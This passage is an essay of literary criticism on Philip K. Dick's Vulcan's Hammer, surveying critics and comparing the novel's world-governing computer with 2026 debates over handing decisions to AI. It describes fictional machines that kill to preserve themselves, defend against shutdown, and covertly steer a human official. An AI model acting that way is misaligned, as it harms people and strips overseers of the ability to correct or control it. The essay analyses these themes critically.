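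This is a reasonable complaint about an adventure story, since readers usually want a side to support, but it matters less in a political parable. The Healers' followers kill a minor official in the street, Unity spies on its own staff and the computer murders a schoolteacher, so it would be odd to feel enthusiastic about any of them. The doubt about stability is harder to dismiss. The seventy nations gave computers power because they were afraid of another atomic war, and blowing up Vulcan 3 doesn't address that fear.

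P. Schuyler Miller, reviewing the book in *Analog* in November 1961, called it a "tired-formula story" and said "It turns out just as you'd suppose." In 1958 he had told readers that Dick's name on a paperback made it worth its thirty-five cents, and he admitted that this book was more of a let-down because Dick had done so much better. The book does have the stock parts he lists: a hidden super-computer, an efficient underground and officials plotting against one another. But it departs from the usual formula by having an older computer, Vulcan 2, found the underground. Miller mentions Vulcan 2 only as still functioning "under a canopy of dust and cobwebs", perhaps to avoid giving away the surprise.

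### An apprentice work

Later critics have mostly treated the book as practice for better ones. Suvin (1975), in *P.K. Dick's Opus*, divides Dick's career into three periods and puts *Vulcan's Hammer* at the end of the early novels, just before *The Man in the High Castle* (1962). Suvin thinks the change was mainly in how Dick used point of view. Dick usually wrote in the third person from one character's point of view at a time, so that readers come to understand even the people who do harm. He did this fully for the first time in *The Man in the High Castle*, with several characters sharing the story. In *Vulcan's Hammer*, Suvin finds only Barris's and Dill's points of view, with Marion "coming a poor third". He thinks Father Fields should logically have had one too, and notes that the computer has none either, although Dick later gave one to an equally destructive character in *Martian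 Time-Slip*.

The complaint about Fields is fair, since the Healers are half of the political argument and readers see them almost entirely from outside. The computer is a less clear case. Dick never shows its thoughts, so readers, like Barris, have to guess from its actions whether Vulcan 3 kills to do its job or to stay alive. That uncertainty seems right for a story about a machine that almost nobody is allowed to inspect, though Dick may not have planned it.

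Suvin is kinder to the book than most. He counts it among the early dystopias in which Dick looks at the rulers from the inside as well as at the people they rule. He says Dick's novels of those years that are not mainly dystopian, including *Dr. Futurity*, "are best forgotten". Fantasy Literature quotes Dick's biographer Lawrence Sutin calling *Vulcan's Hammer* and *Dr. Futurity* "Phil's two worst-ever SF novels", and according to Black Gate's *Recomplicated Realities* he gave each 1 on a scale of 1 to 10. The critic David Pringle called *Vulcan's Hammer* a "very minor work". It comes 33rd in Reviews from My Couch's *All 35 of Philip K. Dick’s science fiction novels, ranked*.

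The reviewer at Fantasy Literature mildly recommends the book as a quick, complicated story in which any Unity official might secretly be a Healer, or the other way round, but misses Dick's humour and his usual doubts about what is real. Few defend the ending. Sutin said that it "defines anticlimax", and Dick himself had disliked the novella's ending. Critics had made similar complaints about his other early books. Frederik Pohl, for example, wrote that *Time Out of Joint* "doesn't exactly end. It disintegrates."

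Most of these verdicts concern pace, humour and plotting. A badly paced novel can still contain a good account of how people might lose control of a government, so the low marks do not show whether the book works as a parable.

### A warning about machines, or about governments

When the film was announced in 2021, Gizmodo called the story "eerily prescient" in *Vulcan’s Hammer, Philip K. Dick’s 1960 Tale of AI Gone Wild*. Renner (2021), in *Vulcan’s Hammer Movie Cast, Plot and Everything to Know*, reported that the film was still in development that November. It seems to have made no progress since, and Diaz (2026), in *Francis Lawrence to Direct an Adaptation of RED RISING Novel*, reports that its director has taken on an adaptation of another book.

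People who read the novel as a warning differ on what it warns against. The reviewer at Reviews from My Couch says that governments handing power to a supercomputer have become a staple of science fiction, as in the *Terminator* films, but that the idea was more eye-opening when Dick wrote. Still, the reviewer reads the book mainly as a cautionary tale about big government, including schools that indoctrinate children and officials who care more about holding power than about improving society. A world government under a human president could indoctrinate children and reward intrigue in the same way, so this warning doesn't depend on the computer.

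Literary scholars have paid more attention to the machine. Laurence Rickels stresses that human irrationality makes a rational system run by a computer look like the remedy for war. The scholar who compares Vulcan 3 to the inspector of a panopticon reads the story more broadly, as one in which people build a superior intelligence for their own benefit and then lose control of it, much as Victor Frankenstein does with his creature. In this reading, Vulcan 3 itself becomes a creator when it builds the hammers.

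The comparison with Frankenstein, whose creature escapes from him, fits the hammers well, but it leaves out the Lisbon agreement. In that treaty, the nations of 1993 deliberately gave Vulcan 3 its authority, which it held for decades before it killed anyone.

The same scholar thinks the novel criticises a culture obsessed with speed, which favours computers because they gather data and settle policy quickly. The scholar cites Dill skipping irritably through a film about Barris, and Barris's life, which contains little but work. This is the weakest part of the interpretation. Government by Vulcan 3 is slow, as Barris finds when he tries to ask it an urgent question. Dill defends the computer to the schoolchildren as impartial and hardly mentions its speed. The rebels most need to be quick, and Father Fields says they do not need luck, only speed.

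The scholar's last main claim is that Vulcan 3 cannot replace human rulers because it has no ethics. Yet the scholar also quotes Vulcan 2's report that its successor deals in ultimate values, and takes this as a sign of personality and social understanding. A machine with ultimate values cares about something, so it is not simply a calculator that lacks a moral sense.

The claim can be defended if it is made more exact, because having values is different from having good ones. Vulcan 3 might value order, or its own existence, above everything else and give no weight to the people it governs. Barris's remark that they are objects to the computer suggests this, as does the murder of Agnes Parker. The difference matters in practice because owners might hope to give values to a machine that has none, but a machine that already has bad values may resist any attempt to change them.

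Barris's letter to Rachel Pitt is much weaker evidence of the computer's coldness than it looks. In it, he contrasts himself with Vulcan 3, which has stayed silent through so many deaths. He takes that silence for a lack of feeling, but Dill had been keeping the Healers out of Vulcan 3's data, so it may not have known about the deaths. The scholar's view that ethics separates people from the machine is also hard to accept, because a crowd of clerks and housewives kills Arthur Pitt in the first chapter.

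Writers seem to have made little or no use of the novel in work on AI safety or AI governance, the study of the rules and institutions that determine what AI systems may do and who is responsible for them. Those who read it as a parable are mainly literary scholars and reviewers, and they have been more interested in what the computer stands for than in how Unity's institutions fail, though those institutions are the best thing in the book.

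### Where the parable is apt

Dick's account of how the computer gets its authority is more believable than a sudden revolt. After a war that nearly destroyed them, frightened governments lawfully give it powers they would probably have refused it in calmer times, and their reason is easy to respect. Their mistake is partly in the terms of the treaty, because one that leaves nobody a lawful way to refuse an order is likely to outlast the emergency.

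The parable also works well as a warning about depending on a gatekeeper. Putting a human being between a powerful computer and the world does not by itself make the computer safe. Dill holds that position, so nobody else can check what the machine has said or been told. AI companies' unreleased models are a rough modern comparison. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites an Axios report based on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that increasingly capable internal models had led employees to ask whether some systems could safely be released at all.

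Holding back a dangerous model may be the responsible choice, just as Dill had a decent reason for hiding the Healers. But it still leaves outsiders relying on a few insiders to learn about the strongest systems. The comparison is limited because a company has many employees, some of whom talk to reporters, while Unity has one Managing Director and Barris has nobody to ask.

Dick is perhaps most perceptive about the officials who side with the computer. By law, Vulcan 3 decides policy, and Dill really has deceived it, so a Director need not be a fanatic to take its side. He can tell himself that he is defending the peace by upholding the law, and he may also be defending his job. The reviewer at Reviews from My Couch notices that Dick has some sympathy for bureaucrats. That sympathy makes the split among the Directors more convincing. The computer needs people to run its police and schools,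 and it can get their help without persuading them that it is good, as long as they still believe that obedience is their duty.

### Where it fits badly

The ending depends on Vulcan 3 being one machine in one building. Barris has to get past the hammers, but then a single bomb is enough to destroy the computer. Bombing one room would not destroy software that can run in many places at once, which follows from Bostrom's point about machines that can copy themselves. Even the scholar who finds hope in the ending concedes that destroying one AI would not guarantee victory, because people could build a more advanced one. The rushed battle therefore weakens the parable as well as the story. Dick makes it very hard to get a lawful decision against the computer, and then lets a hundred picked men solve the problem by force.

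Dick also gives his world government a monopoly on computers like Vulcan 3, with no market for them and no rival firm offering a better one. Today's leading AI systems come from companies that compete for customers and investors. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 and soon fell below their first-day price. A company in that position has reasons unrelated to world peace to automate more work, and it can lose customers to rivals if it holds back.

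Competition makes one person with Dill's power less likely, since a government that distrusts one company's system can consult another's. But it also makes restraint harder. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. The Lisbon agreement was meant to end that kind of reasoning by putting every nation under the same computer. A reader who worries mainly about the computer's monopoly could underestimate the danger of the arms race it was meant to stop.

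Another difference is why people don't understand what is happening. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore", because the systems that run finance, politics and science will be too complicated for them. In Unity the cause is mostly secrecy, and Barris understands the situation quite well once he learns what Dill has hidden and what Vulcan 2 wrote. Opening the files would have helped Unity a great deal, but it would do much less for people who couldn't understand them.

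### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI. On 25 November Mills reported in Axios that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give up some decision-making power to AI systems far more intelligent than people. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, and say that people should drive much less once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers. By the same reasoning, refusing to give AI control might even be unethical if it could prevent disasters better than any person.

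Critics saw a slippery slope. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, appealed to the Book of Genesis, in which God gives human beings dominion over the Earth. In the novel, Marion Fields makes a similar complaint in class, saying that the Lisbon laws dethroned God.

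Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. By Castro's account, he thought the report had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society, which he opposes, and an AI that completes a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also said companies might need to slow or stop some uses of AI, including having it develop its own successors without enough human supervision. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

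Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Some of those remarks fit his distinction better than others. In February he had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", which could describe many separate tasks. But in a 2024 essay he had imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. He offered this only as one possibility and suggested that the AI's judgements could derive from human values. He had also said that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, which is very nearly Marion's objection to Dill.

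The distinction between governing and completing a task would rule out the Lisbon agreement, but it would not obviously rule out Vulcan 2, which holds no office and only answers questions from Dill, the head of Unity, yet steers him for its own purposes. Wang and Altman therefore have a point when they worry about a gradual handover, since a system can gain influence over a government one useful task at a time, without a formal agreement.

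But Amodei's complaint about slogans also has some merit. Unity could truthfully say that people are in charge, since a person heads it, others run its regions, and Dill reads every answer before it leaves Vulcan 3's room. A promise of human control means little unless somebody can overrule the machine and can find out enough to know when to do it.

Amodei wrote that neither efficiency nor security is worth sacrificing "legitimacy or self-determination". The governments at Lisbon made almost exactly that sacrifice for security, but they did so with much of the planet in ruins. The executives of 2026 have not had to defend their principles under those conditions.
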